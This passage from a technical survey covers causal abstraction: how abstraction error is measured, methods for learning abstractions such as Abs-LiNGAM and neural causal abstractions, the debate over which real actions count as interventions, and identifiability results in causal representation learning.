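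Six further small experiments compared the measures on wrong descriptions that either matched the passive data or failed only under particular interventions. The causal abstraction error detected the wrong description in all six, but in only four without disturbing the ignored variables. In one experiment, where the wrong description omitted a hidden common cause, the error was near 0 without the disturbance and near 1 with it. Interchange intervention accuracy detected two of the six. This common measure for neural networks copies internal values from one run into another and checks only the output.

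The six experiments favour causal measures by design, because they test errors that passive data cannot reveal. Only two of the ten larger systems had any ignored variables, so most of the evidence for disturbing ignored variables comes from the small experiments. In one of the small experiments, disturbing these variables also raised the score of the correct description, which made the wrong description harder to detect.

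About 30 sampled interventions were enough for most systems, but the number depends on how often the error shows. In one series of tests, a neural network ranked the numbers in a list, and the wrong description failed only when the first number was the smallest. This happens in one out of every ℓ lists of ℓ numbers, and the number of interventions needed grew in proportion to ℓ. If an error affects one intervention in 100, it takes about 300 random interventions to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

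### Ties between abstractions

The causal abstraction error measures the quality of a map chosen in advance. Méloux and colleagues warn that a sufficiently contrived map could have a low error, and a learning algorithm that searches through all maps may well find such a map.

Even simple maps can tie. Suppose that smoking raises the risk of cancer from 30% to 70% in both models. The natural map has no error. Neither does the map that swaps smokers with non-smokers and cancer with its absence, because the two risks add up to 100%. This tie affects only the names of the values, but others affect the content. For the two independent particles on a line, a model that keeps only the first particle's position is an exact abstraction, and so is one that keeps only the second's. They are equally simple and lose equally much information. Adding a penalty for size or information loss therefore doesn't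 help, and the choice has to come from what the researcher supplies:

| Method | What the researcher supplies | What the method learns |
|---|---|---|
| Causal feature learning | Detailed data, a chosen effect and some experiments | Groups of states with the same effect |
| Joint map learning | Two models and a matching of their variables | How to merge the values of each variable |
| Abs-LiNGAM | Detailed data and a small sample that includes the high-level variables | A linear summary and both models |
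| Neural causal abstractions | Detailed data, groups of variables and a graph over the groups | A neural causal model of the groups |
| Unsupervised discovery | Detailed data, some of it from experiments, and the number of high-level variables | The high-level variables and their model |

### Grouping states by their effects

Causal feature learning, a method from Chalupka and colleagues, groups images that have the same effect on a chosen behaviour. The choice of behaviour determines a single grouping, but finding it directly would require an experiment on every image.

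Their shortcut starts with passive data. An algorithm estimates the probability of the behaviour for each image and groups the images with equal probabilities. The researcher then experiments on one image from each group and merges the groups that have the same effect. In the two-bar example, the passive data give four groups and the experiments reduce them to two. Chalupka and colleagues proved that this works for almost all probability distributions, because images with different effects would have the same probability in the passive data only by coincidence. Such images would be put in one group, and the effect measured for one would be wrongly assigned to the other.

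With limited data, estimated probabilities are rarely exactly equal, so the analyst has to choose a threshold for treating them as equal. A loose threshold merges images with slightly different effects, and a strict one leaves too many groups.

The targeted reduction method of Kekić, Schölkopf and Besserve also starts from a chosen target. It uses data from interventions that shift detailed variables to learn a small causal model of what changes the target.

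### Learning maps between two known models

Two laboratories may have separate models of the same disease and want only to translate between them. Zennaro, Drávucz and colleagues proposed a method for this in 2023. The researcher supplies both models and states which low-level variables correspond to each high-level variable. The algorithm then searches for the way of merging low-level values into high-level ones that minimises the largest Jensen–Shannon distance over the interventions.

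The method has to learn the maps for all variables together, because each map is used in several comparisons. For example, the map for tar deposits both summarises the outcome of an intervention on smoking and translates interventions on tar, and the best map for one purpose may be poor for the other. Trying every combination of maps quickly becomes impossible, because there are 55,980 ways to merge ten values into three labelled groups, and each further variable multiplies the number of combinations. The method therefore lets a value belong partly to several groups during the search, so that it can improve the maps in small steps.

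The given high-level model rules out many abstractions, but abstractions that differ only by swapping values can still have the same error. If the low-level and high-level models conflict, the algorithm returns the abstraction with the lowest error, and the remaining error doesn't show which model is wrong.

### Linear models

In *Learning Causal Abstractions of Linear Structural Causal Models*, Massidda, Magliacane and Bacciu (2024) study the case where both models and the map between them are linear. They prove that every strong abstraction is then constructive, provided that effects along different paths do not cancel out. This confirms Beckers and Halpern's conjecture for linear models under that assumption.

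They also give a necessary and sufficient condition on the coefficients, which amounts to applying the matching condition for weighted sums, bᵀA = c·aᵀ, to every pair of groups. Here a and b are the weights used to summarize the first and second groups, A contains the effects of the first group's members on the second group's members with all other groups held fixed, and c is the coefficient of the high-level arrow.

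For example, let the summaries be X₁ + X₂ and X₃ + X₄, with

X₃ := X₁ + N₃ and X₄ := 2X₂ + X₃ + N₄.

Raising X₁ by 1 raises X₃ by 1, which in turn raises X₄ by 1. Raising X₂ by 1 raises X₄ by 2. Either way the second sum rises by 2, so c = 2 and the abstraction is valid. Without the arrow from X₃ to X₄, the two effects would be 1 and 2, and no single value of c would fit both. So whether an abstraction is valid can depend on causal links inside a group, which the high-level model doesn't show.

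Under this condition, if the high-level model has an arrow from one variable to another, every low-level variable summarized by the first must influence at least one summarized by the second, either directly or through variables that no summary uses. If there is no such arrow, none of them may do so.

Abs-LiNGAM uses this consequence to speed up causal discovery:

1. Estimate the weights of the linear summary from a small sample in which someone has measured both the low-level and the high-level variables.
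2. Apply the weights to a much larger low-level sample, and learn the high-level model from the result.
3. Work out which low-level paths the high-level model rules out.
4. Learn the low-level model without considering those paths.

In simulations by Massidda and colleagues, this took substantially less time than DirectLiNGAM, an existing method that learns the low-level model without a summary.

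The method needs no experiments because it assumes that the noise is not normally distributed. The pressure and the gauge reading fitted arrows in both directions equally well because they followed normal distributions. With other kinds of noise, the part of the effect that the cause does not explain is independent of the cause, but reversing the arrow removes this independence. Abs-LiNGAM therefore fails if the noise is normal or there is a hidden common cause. Badly estimated weights can also make it exclude low-level arrows that exist. It doesn't choose the high-level variables, which someone must already have measured for the small sample.

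### Neural causal abstractions and lossy summaries

The neural causal abstractions that Xia and Bareinboim introduced in 2024 require neither a detailed causal model nor measurements of the high-level variables. The researcher divides the detailed variables into groups and supplies a cluster DAG, which shows how the groups affect each other. One neural network compresses the values in each group, and others learn to generate the compressed data in the graph's order. The researcher can use the resulting model to answer high-level causal questions. Its answers only have to match the detailed system for the questions of interest, such as how one group's compressed values affect another's, and may be wrong for other questions.

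To check whether observational data are enough to determine an effect, one can train two models that both fit the data and the causal graph, making the effect as high as possible in one and as low as possible in the other. If both models give the same effect, the data are enough.

This approach assumes that all detailed values with the same summary have the same effects. Compression easily breaks that assumption, because a network trained to reconstruct images may discard details that affect an outcome. Xia and Bareinboim therefore extended the theory in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*. In their example, two companies sell two cheap insurance plans, plans 1 and 2, and one expensive plan, plan 3. Insurers approve 90% of claims under plans 1 and 3 but only 10% under plan 2. Plan 1 makes up 80% of the cheap plans sold by the first company and 20% of those sold by the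 second.

The effect of giving someone "a cheap plan" is ambiguous, like the effect of raising total cholesterol. Xia and Bareinboim define it by drawing the plan from the usual mix at that person's company, much as Zhu and colleagues define their natural intervention. The approval rate is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 at the first company and 0.26 at the second. Their model gives each company half the customers, so the overall rate is 0.50. Their figure of 0.596 instead uses shares of 70% and 30%.

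The coarse graph also needs an arrow from company to approval. In the detailed model, the company affects approval only through the plan. Once plans 1 and 2 are merged, the company still helps predict which cheap plan a customer has, so it affects approval even when somebody sets the plan to "cheap". In general, if Z causes X, X causes Y and the summary of X is lossy, the graph needs an arrow from Z to Y. If a lossy X causes both Z and Y, the graph needs a hidden common cause of both, because the lost detail influences them. With these and one further rule for hidden common causes, the corrected graph contains exactly the constraints that hold for the summaries. An effect can then be calculated from the detailed data whenever standard methods can calculate it from the summarised data and the corrected graph.

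Xia and Bareinboim acknowledge that the intervention could be defined in many other ways. For instance, drawing plans 1 and 2 with equal probability at both companies would give an approval rate of 0.5 at each. The summary can lose information without making the model inconsistent, but no actual plan has an approval rate of 0.74.

### Unsupervised discovery

All the methods so far rely on a person to choose an effect, supply a model, measure the high-level variables or group the low-level ones. In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar replace these choices with an assumption about the low-level graph. Suppose that three genes each influence the same four others. The graph has 12 arrows, but a single factor could explain them all, with three arrows leading in and four leading out. The method assumes that a small number of such factors accounts for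 every arrow, which means that the matrix of arrows has a low "Boolean rank".

Each factor's value is a function of the variables that lead into it, so the factors summarize the low-level variables. Saulus and colleagues prove that the causal model over the factors is a uniform transformation of the low-level model. But the factors are not unique, because one could split a factor in two without changing anything measurable. They therefore assume that each factor has at least two anchors, one variable that influences only this factor and one that only this factor influences. This assumption determines the graph, except for the order of the factors. The other variables can still contribute to several factors, which constructive abstraction forbids.

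Even then, the data do not determine the factors' values, because one can double a factor and halve its effects, or relabel its values in any other reversible way. If each factor is a linear function of its inputs, only its scale and zero point remain undetermined.

The algorithm searches for the graph and mechanisms that make the observational and experimental data most probable. The graph must have no loops, contain anchors and have few arrows. Saulus and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated systems with 16 to 128 variables, matching the learned factors to the true ones and measuring their correlation. The correlation averaged 0.83 across 13 experiments in which the theory allows the factors to be recovered up to scale and zero point.

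Arbitrary mixtures of the true factors also correlate with them, which makes that figure less impressive. In six of the settings, random mixtures scored between 0.64 and 0.70, and the learned factors scored between 0.73 and 0.93. The narrowest margin was 0.73 against 0.68. When all the mechanisms were nonlinear, the average correlation fell to 0.63. A measure that allows for nonlinear relabelling gave 0.79 with 64 variables and 0.70 with 16.

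The researchers also applied the method to five small neural networks that recognise multiples of 6. By the more tolerant measure, the learned factors had an average score of 0.72 for relevant concepts, such as divisibility by 2, and 0.07 for irrelevant ones, such as divisibility by 7. The factors matched divisibility by 3 much less well, scoring 0.32. We cannot tell from the score whether the method missed this concept or the networks solved the task in another way.

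The user must also specify how many factors the algorithm should look for. The guarantees assume that this number is correct, and Saulus and colleagues leave open what the method finds when the number is wrong.

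## Which real actions count as interventions

Abstraction error compares two models, each under an intervention that changes some of its equations or conditional distributions. In a laboratory, people give drugs, turn knobs and move objects, and someone has to decide which intervention each action corresponds to. The mathematics of causal models contains no rule for deciding this, so when a prediction fails, its defender can always say that the action was not the intervention in the model. The names of the variables can make the match look obvious, because anyone can guess what "set the pressure to 5" is supposed to mean.

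### A dispute about failed predictions

Jørgensen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a conversation between two researchers, Omar and Sofia. Omar has measured two quantities, A and B, which have the same joint distribution as the boiler pressure and the gauge reading. Sofia is sure that A causes B. She predicts that if Omar intervenes to set B to 5, A will still follow N(0, 1). Omar tries three times:

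| Attempt | Result | Sofia's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A follows N(2, 4) and B follows N(0, 7) | Wrong action, because B still varies |
| 2 | A is always 1 and B is always 5 | Wrong action, because Omar also set A |
| 3 | A follows N(0, 1) and B is always 5 | Right action, which confirms that A causes B |

Her first objection is fair, but the second is harder to justify. If B causes A, setting B to 5 should change A, so a change in A would be evidence against her. She takes it as a sign that Omar made a mistake. In effect, she accepts an action as do(B = 5) only if it fixes B at 5 and leaves the distribution of A unchanged. Her prediction then can't fail, even if B causes A, because it repeats the condition for accepting the action.

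Someone who believes that B causes A can use the same defence. Their model predicts that A will follow N(2.5, 0.5) when B is set to 5. The third attempt gives N(0, 1) instead, but they can reply that Omar must have changed A as well.

Sofia may still be right about the second attempt. If A is the boiler pressure and Omar used a regulator to hold it at 1 while he jammed the needle at 5, anyone watching would agree that he did two things. But you can't tell this from the measured distributions of A and B.

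### Interpretation and interventional validity

Jørgensen and colleagues make the matching of actions to interventions explicit. An *interpretation* is a rule that takes an action and a list of interventions in a model, and picks out the interventions on the list that the action counts as. It can pick one, several or none, but it never counts leaving the system alone as an intervention. A model that fits the passive data is *interventionally valid*, for a given list and interpretation, if the following holds for every action a and every intervention d on the list:

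if a counts as d, then distribution of Z under a = distribution in the model under d.

Validity is therefore a property of a model together with a list and an interpretation. Emulation requires only that some intervention reproduce the result of each action. Validity is stricter, requiring that every intervention the interpretation assigns to an action reproduce that action's result. A model is still trivially valid if the interpretation counts no action as an intervention, because the model then makes no predictions about actions.

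### The circular interpretation

The most obvious interpretation copies the mathematical definition of an intervention. An action counts as a given intervention if it meets three conditions:

1. Each variable that the intervention targets has the new conditional distribution, given its parents, that the intervention specifies.
2. Every other variable keeps its old conditional distribution.
3. The resulting joint distribution has all the independences that the graph implies.

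Under this interpretation, every model that fits the passive data is valid. The third condition implies that the real joint distribution is the product of each variable's conditional distribution given its parents. The first two conditions imply that these factors are the new ones for the targets and the old ones for every other variable. The model multiplies the same factors to calculate its prediction, so any action that meets the conditions produces the predicted distribution. An action with a different result doesn't count as the intervention, so no experiment can refute the model, whichever way its arrows point.

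Even the model in which total cholesterol causes heart disease is valid. A drug that raises only LDL changes the distribution of the heart-disease score among people with a given total, so it counts as an intervention on both total cholesterol and the heart-disease score. A drug that raises LDL and HDL equally counts as an intervention on total cholesterol alone, and the model correctly predicts its effect.

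*Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* (1995) calls a decision a direct intervention on a variable if the decision affects everything else only through that variable, and notes that whether it does so depends on the underlying causal relationships. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* raises a similar worry about computer scientist Judea Pearl's definition, which requires an intervention on X to leave every other mechanism intact, apparently including any mechanism by which X affects Y. One would then have to know about that mechanism before using an intervention to find out whether it exists.

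The philosopher James Woodward defines an intervention on X with respect to Y as one that takes complete control of X, does not affect Y by a route that bypasses X, and is unrelated to other causes of Y. These conditions refer to several causal relationships, but not to the one between X and Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore argues that the circularity need not be vicious. It adds that people learn about causes from experiments, which would be hard to explain if they had to know what X affects to recognise an intervention on X.

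To apply Woodward's definition to the second attempt, Omar and Sofia need to know whether Omar's action affected A by a route that bypasses B. They could find out by looking at the regulator. They can't tell from the distributions alone whether the change in A was an effect of B or a direct effect of what Omar did.

### Five requirements and an impossibility result

Another interpretation might avoid the circularity without outside knowledge. Jørgensen and colleagues list five properties that one might want from it:

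- **D0:** If an action counts as an intervention, it gives the targets the conditional distributions that the intervention specifies.
- **D1:** If an action has the result that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
- **D2:** An action does not count as two interventions with different predicted results.
- **D3:** Whether an action counts as an intervention does not depend on what else is on the list.
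- **D4:** An action that creates dependences the graph rules out does not count as an intervention.

Each sounds reasonable, but only the circular interpretation can satisfy D1 to D4, at least for actions that change the distribution of the variables. D0 then follows.

To see why, suppose that an action counts as an intervention d. By D4, its result has the independences that the graph implies, so the result factorizes along the graph. Let b be the intervention that replaces every old factor with the corresponding factor of the result, so that b predicts the result exactly. Now add b to the list. By D1 the action counts as b, and by D3 it still counts as d. D2 then requires b and d to predict the same distribution, so d's prediction is correct too. Conversely, D1 makes the action count as every intervention on the list that predicts its result. An action therefore counts as exactly those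 interventions that correctly predict its result.

In Omar's second attempt, A is always 1 and B is always 5. Suppose this counts as do(B = 5) in the model where A causes B. The model predicts this result for do(A = 1, B = 5), so by D1 the action counts as that intervention too. But the model predicts that A follows N(0, 1) under do(B = 5) and that A is always 1 under do(A = 1, B = 5), which violates D2. The action therefore can't count as do(B = 5), so Sofia's excuse is valid.

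Jørgensen and colleagues think that every reasonable interpretation satisfies D0, so avoiding circularity means giving up at least one of D1 to D4. Giving up only D4 isn't enough. A model that leaves out an arrow can then fail, because an action may create a dependence between the unconnected variables, but a model with an arrow between every pair of variables still passes every test because it rules out no dependences. Omar and Sofia's models are both of this kind. Jørgensen and colleagues construct only one interpretation that gives up D3 alone. It relies on an arbitrary ranking of interventions, and they don't expect it to be useful. Their main proposals give up D1, D2 or both.

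### Accepting only perfect interventions

A perfect intervention makes its targets independent of their parents. If only perfect interventions are acceptable, D1 no longer holds, because an action can behave exactly like a soft intervention without counting as one.

Under this interpretation, the action must give the targets the right distributions and respect the independences of the graph. Each remaining variable must still depend on its parents or, if it has none, keep its old distribution. The way it depends on its parents may change, so the model's prediction can be wrong. For example, after a drug raises LDL by 1, the heart-disease score (HD) still depends on total cholesterol (TC), so the drug counts as an intervention on TC, and its effect refutes the model TC → HD.

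The drawback is that the model makes no predictions about purely soft interventions. For example, recalibrating the gauge so that B := A/2 + n doesn't count as an intervention, even though the model in which pressure drives the gauge can describe the change correctly.

Mixed actions cause a worse problem, because they can refute a good model. Suppose a mechanic recalibrates the gauge in this way and turns up the heater, so that the pressure follows N(1, 1). Because the reading still depends on the pressure, the action counts as an intervention on the pressure alone. The model predicts a mean reading of 1, but the real mean is 1/2. The model's arrow points in the right direction, and its prediction would have been correct if the interpretation had taken the recalibration into account. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, an action that combines a perfect intervention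 on one variable with a soft intervention on another can always refute the model in this way. But if every available action is a perfect intervention in the model, the model is valid for any list.

### Accepting only single-variable interventions

Another option is to ignore what an action does to variables outside the intervention. Any action that fixes B at 5 then counts as do(B = 5), whatever happens to A. More generally, the action must respect the graph's independences and give the targets the specified conditional distributions, which must differ from the passive ones. D2 then fails, because Omar's second attempt counts as do(A = 1), do(B = 5), and both together.

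That attempt now refutes both Sofia's model, which predicts that A will follow N(0, 1) under do(B = 5), and the reversed model, which predicts N(2.5, 0.5). A model with no arrow doesn't fit the passive data, so no model of A and B is valid if this action is available and do(B = 5) is on the list.

If every available action is a single-variable intervention in the model, the model is valid for any list. This is why reversing the original arrow between the example's two binary variables still gave a valid model. However, under similarly mild conditions, a single action on several variables at once can refute the model for some list. If Ng and colleagues are right that real changes often affect several mechanisms, few models will remain valid.

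Such strictness has some philosophical support. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most natural reading of "if an intervention set X to x, Y would be y" is that Y would be y after every such intervention, at least in the circumstances that the model covers. However, this reading applies only to actions that meet a causal definition of an intervention, such as Woodward's, while the single-variable interpretation counts any action that gives X the value x.

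Counting every action as an intervention also conflicts with how people use "if". If every action that fixes B at 5 leaves A following N(0, 1), then so does an action that fixes B at 5 and A at 0, which is impossible because A is then always 0. Jørgensen and colleagues compare this with an example by the philosopher David Lewis, in which a party would have been lively if Otto had come, but dreary if Otto and Anna had both come. The two claims are compatible because the first is about the situation where Otto comes and things otherwise stay as close as possible to what actually happened, so Anna is absent.

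### Accepting only the simplest action

Lewis's idea suggests that an action should count as a particular intervention only if it is the simplest way to carry out that intervention. Suppose a sedentary person wants to know how smoking a pack of cigarettes over a week would affect their heart. Researchers could pay similar people to smoke a pack and measure their hearts before and after. If the participants also started exercising to offset the harm, the study would no longer answer the question. The researchers can't ask them to keep everything else the same, because smokers take smoking breaks and carry lighters, and the heart must be free to change. But they can object that smoking and exercising is not the simplest way to take up smoking.

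To make this precise, Jørgensen and colleagues assign a complexity to each action. From all the actions that count as a given intervention under the single-variable interpretation, they keep only those with the lowest complexity. The resulting interpretation can violate both D1 and D2. A complicated action can also no longer refute a model if a simpler action counts as the same intervention.

This approach requires somebody to supply a measure of complexity from outside the model. Counting how many variables an action changes according to the model would bring back the circularity, because Sofia could again dismiss Omar's second attempt as too complex. For this reason, Jørgensen and colleagues reject a 1998 proposal by David Galles and Pearl to measure the distance between possible worlds by the number of local interventions that lead from one to the other.

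Their example with six positions shows how much depends on the measure. Positions 1, 2 and 3 are on the left, and 4, 5 and 6 are on the right. A person gains 1 at an odd-numbered position and loses 1 at an even-numbered one. If nobody intervenes, the person chooses each position with equal probability. A coarse model records only the side and the reward, with an arrow from side to reward. It gives a 2/3 chance of a gain on the left, where two of the three positions are odd, and 1/3 on the right.

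An experimenter can choose the position in any way, including at random. The coarse model fails under the single-variable interpretation because always going to position 1 counts as "go left" and guarantees a gain. Under the simplest-action interpretation, the result depends on which way of going left is simplest.

One possible measure of an action's complexity is 1 divided by the entropy of the position. Entropy is 0 if the position is certain and highest if all positions are equally likely, so an action with high entropy is less specific and, in that sense, simpler. Another possible measure is the average number of steps from the starting point, which is two for positions 2 and 5 and three for the others.

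| Way of going left | Chance of a gain | Complexity by entropy (in bits) | Complexity by steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability | 2/3 | 0.63 | 2.67 |
| 1 or 3 with equal probability | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Always 1 | 1 | Infinite | 3 |
| Always 2 | 0 | Infinite | 2 |

If we measure simplicity by entropy, the simplest way to go left is to choose evenly among the three positions. This gives a 2/3 chance of a gain, as the model predicts. The same reasoning works for going right, so the model is valid under this measure. If we instead measure simplicity by number of steps, the simplest way to go left is to always choose position 2, which guarantees a loss, and the simplest way to go right is to always choose position 5, which guarantees a gain. Someone who used the model to pick a side and then took the shortest route would go left and lose every time.

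The entropy measure works here partly because the passive choices are evenly spread. Suppose instead that people who go left choose position 1 in 60% of cases and each of the other two in 20%. The chance of a gain on the left is then 0.8 in passive data, and a model that fits the data predicts this. The action that is simplest by entropy still gives a chance of 2/3, so the model fails. Zhu and colleagues' natural intervention would draw from the usual mix and give 0.8, but people who are told to go left need not follow that mix either.

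### The regress in causal abstraction

Jørgensen and colleagues argue that causal abstraction's intervention map ω does not solve this problem. The map specifies which low-level interventions correspond to each high-level one. For example, an action would count as setting total cholesterol to a given value if it set LDL and HDL to values that ω translates into that total. But we would then need to know which treatments count as setting LDL and HDL. Answering that in the same way would require a still more detailed model with its own intervention map, and so on without end.

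Woodward's theory faces a similar charge, because he defines causes in terms of possible interventions and interventions in terms of causes. In *Interdefining Causation and Intervention* (2009), Baumgartner argues that to establish that I₁ is an intervention on X, one would have to show that I₁ causes X, which by Woodward's definition requires an intervention I₂ on I₁. Showing that I₂ causes I₁ requires a further intervention I₃, and the chain never ends. Checking that I₁ affects Y only through X starts a second chain.

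Baumgartner accepts that the two definitions together are informative, but concludes that nobody could use them to discover a causal relationship in a finite number of steps. He argues that stopping the chains with prior causal knowledge, or by assuming that some variable qualifies as an intervention, does not work. His conclusion is not an objection to experiments as such, and he leaves room for methods that treat causation as a basic concept or define it without mentioning interventions.

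Even if the low-level interventions are clear, abstraction may not preserve validity. In an example from Jørgensen and colleagues, the low-level model has a single variable X, which is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4, and the available actions set X to any of these numbers. With only one variable, every action is a single-variable intervention, so the model is valid under the single-variable interpretation. The high-level model rewrites the number as two binary digits:

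| X | Y₁ | Y₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |

Y₁ and Y₂ are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and they are independent, so there is no arrow between them. The model with Y₁ and Y₂ is a τ-abstraction of the model with X. Every pair of digits corresponds to a value of X, and setting X to 1, for instance, corresponds to do(Y₁ = 0, Y₂ = 0). Setting X and then rewriting it as two digits always gives the same result as setting both digits directly.

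Suppose the high-level list also includes do(Y₂ = 0). Setting X to 1 makes Y₂ equal 0, so it counts as do(Y₂ = 0) under the single-variable interpretation. The high-level model predicts that Y₁ will still be 0 or 1 with equal probability, but Y₁ is always 0 after this action. The high-level model is therefore invalid, even though the low-level model is valid. Choosing the simplest action doesn't help, because every available action fixes both digits.

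A τ-abstraction comes with its own list of high-level interventions. In this example, the list contains only the four that set both digits, and the high-level model is still valid for those. Beckers and Halpern's strong abstraction would exclude the model, because no hard intervention on X sets one digit and leaves the other free. The model is also valid if only perfect interventions are acceptable, because an action that changes the distribution of Y₁ then doesn't count as an intervention on Y₂ alone.

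But the perfect-intervention interpretation also has a counterexample, which builds on Massidda and colleagues' model of adding two binary digits. The high-level variable is the sum, from 0 to 3, and fixing the sum's last digit at 1 is a hard intervention in the low-level model but a soft one in the high-level model. Jørgensen and colleagues add an unrelated variable to both models and consider an action that sets it to 0 and also fixes the last digit at 1. In the low-level model, this is a perfect intervention on two variables. In the high-level model, the sum still depends on its inputs, so the action counts as an intervention on the unrelated variable alone. The high-level model therefore predicts an average sum of 1, but the real average is 1.5. Although definitions of abstraction guarantee that the two models agree with each other, the high-level model's predictions about actions can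 still fail if the interpretation pairs actions with interventions differently from ω.

### What can settle the question

The regress can stop at a model that people already trust. *But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?*, an online explanation of exact transformations, notes that grounding one model in another feels like "turtles all the way down", but suggests that in practice the chain ends with something like physics or computation. It also treats the model with LDL and HDL as trustworthy because, in the example, different ways of producing the same levels have the same effect on the heart. Stopping there is reasonable, but it relies on experience with the treatments tried so far.

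Jørgensen and colleagues accept that the regress ends for artificial neural networks, where setting a neuron's activation has a clear meaning, but consider this an exception. Their own interpretations avoid the regress because they depend only on the distribution of the variables at a single level and, in one case, on the complexity of the actions.

Knowing how a system is built can also help. Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2024), in *A phenomenological account for causality in terms of elementary actions*, imagine a box with several voltage meters and a knob for each. Someone who opens the box and follows the wires may be able to tell which voltage each knob controls directly. Janzing and Garrido Mejia doubt that this works in general, because tracing the wire from a knob to a voltage raises the same kind of causal question as tracing a wire between two voltages. In economics there is even less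 to inspect. Many policies affect gross national product, and it is unclear which affect only that quantity directly.

Scientists often rely on shared conventions instead. A clinical protocol, for example, can specify the dose, the timing and what participants must not do, which excludes the smokers who take up exercise. Jørgensen and colleagues agree that much successful research depends on such restrictions, often unstated. They doubt that a similar consensus exists in causal abstraction or representation learning, where a program may have constructed the variables. They also mention attempts to make a language model more honest. Developers could use human feedback or train the model on a written set of principles, and no convention settles whether these are the same intervention. In such cases, researchers have to write down how they interpret the intervention before the experiment, including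 which other properties may change.

Statisticians who work with potential outcomes address much the same question through the *consistency* assumption, which says that the outcome of people who received a treatment is the outcome they would have had if someone had given it to them. This requires either that all versions of the treatment have the same effect or that the researcher specify the version. Cataract surgery, for instance, varies with the surgeon, the equipment and the time of day. If those differences don't affect the outcome, all such operations can count as one intervention. Researchers still have to check whether the versions have the same effect. Different versions of a change in total cholesterol, for example, have different effects on heart disease.

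## What causal representation learning recovers

In a clinical trial, people can name the quantities that a treatment should change, but in causal representation learning, a program has to find the variables before anyone can ask what an action does to them. Researchers make this task well defined by assuming that the right variables already exist. They assume that true latent variables Z follow a causal model and that an unknown function f turns them into the measured data X = f(Z). The learner then has to invert f.

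Researchers still state the goal this way. Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Block Disentanglement in CRL*, describe the main objective as recovering Z and its causal graph from the data, and want the result to specify "the true underlying system state variables". For a video of a robot arm, these are the joint angles. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, give nearly the same goal but also accept groups of latent variables. Identifiability theorems establish which data and assumptions are enough to recover the variables and graph, and what would stay undetermined even with unlimited data.

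### Why passive data are not enough

In 2019 Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved a negative result in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. They assumed that the latent variables are independent, which should make the task easier. Suppose that Z₁ and Z₂ are independent and each follow N(0, 1). Rotating the plane by 45 degrees gives

Z₁′ = (Z₁ + Z₂)/√2 and Z₂′ = (Z₂ − Z₁)/√2,

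which are also independent and also follow N(0, 1). A mixing function that first undoes the rotation and then applies f produces exactly the same images from the new pair. This works for other continuous distributions too, because one can stretch each variable until it is normal, rotate, and then undo the stretching. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models and found that random starting values and settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method.

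Passive data alone don't reveal whether the latent variables affect each other. Suppose Z₂ := Z₁ + N₂, where the noise N₂ is independent of Z₁. A learner could fit the same data by treating Z₁ and N₂ as the latent variables, with no arrow between them, and computing Z₁ + N₂ inside the mixing function.

### Linear mixing

Data from several contexts help if the causal model changes between contexts and the mixing function doesn't. Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, study the case where f and the causal equations are all linear. In their opening example, Z₂ is pure noise and Z₁ := −Z₂ + N₁, with both noise variances equal to 1. The measured variables are

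X₁ = −2Z₁ + 2Z₂ and X₂ = 2Z₁ − Z₂.

In a second context, an intervention reduces the variance of Z₂ to 1/4. A rival model has two independent latent variables, W₁ and W₂, with X₁ = −2W₁ + 4W₂ and X₂ = 2W₁ − 3W₂, and the intervention reduces the variance of W₂ to 1/4. If the noise is normal, the two models fit both contexts equally well, because they give the same variances and covariances:

| Context | Variance of X₁ | Covariance | Variance of X₂ |
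|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 20 | −16 | 13 |
| Second variable less variable | 8 | −7 | 6.25 |

The models have the same second variable, since W₂ = Z₂, but W₁ is the sum Z₁ + Z₂. To find the variable that changed, Squires and colleagues subtract the inverse covariance matrix of one context from that of the other. Here all four entries of the difference equal 3, so the two contexts differ only in the distribution of X₁ + X₂, which is Z₂. The difference has rank 1 when the changed variable has no causes among the latent variables and rank 2 when it has some, so the rank helps reveal the causal order.

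A third context identifies Z₁. Suppose an intervention sets the variance of Z₁ to 1 and makes it independent of Z₂. The variances of X₁ and X₂ become 8 and 5, and their covariance becomes −6. The only combinations of X₁ and X₂ that are now uncorrelated with X₁ + X₂ are multiples of X₁ + 2X₂, which equals 2Z₁. The rival model fails in this context because its W₁ is now correlated with W₂, and no perfect intervention on one of two unconnected variables could produce that correlation.

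Squires and colleagues prove that this works for any number of latent variables. Passive data and one perfect intervention on each latent variable are enough to recover the variables and their graph, up to the order and scale of the variables. The learner doesn't need to know which variable each context changed. In the worst case, leaving out one of these interventions makes recovery impossible. With one soft intervention on each variable instead, the learner finds only which variables are upstream of which. In a chain Z₃ → Z₂ → Z₁, for example, the learner can't tell whether Z₃ also affects Z₁ directly.

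Their theorem requires at least as many measured variables as latent ones. *Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* (Leyes Carreno, Meroni and Seigal, 2024) removes this requirement and still assumes only one perfect intervention per latent variable.

The assumption that each context changes only one variable is strong. Squires and colleagues suggest treating the internal state of a cell as Z and exposure to each of several small molecules as a context. Each molecule would then have to alter only one mechanism in the cell. They do not expect all molecules to be this selective, so they propose using only those that are. They also provide a statistical test of what the assumption implies.

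This assumption also determines which variables the learner recovers. In the example of two particles on a line, the learner recovers the positions P₁ and P₂ if each context changes the spread of only one position, but it recovers the sum P₁ + P₂ and the difference P₁ − P₂ if each context changes the spread of only one of those.

### Smooth mixing

An image is not a linear function of the positions of the objects in it. In *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023), Julius von Kügelgen and colleagues allow any smooth, reversible mixing function and do not require linear causal equations. Acartürk and colleagues list the main assumptions behind this result and a later one like it:

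1. Each intervention changes the mechanism of exactly one latent variable.
2. The interventions are perfect.
3. Each latent variable has two interventional contexts, and the learner knows which contexts form a pair.
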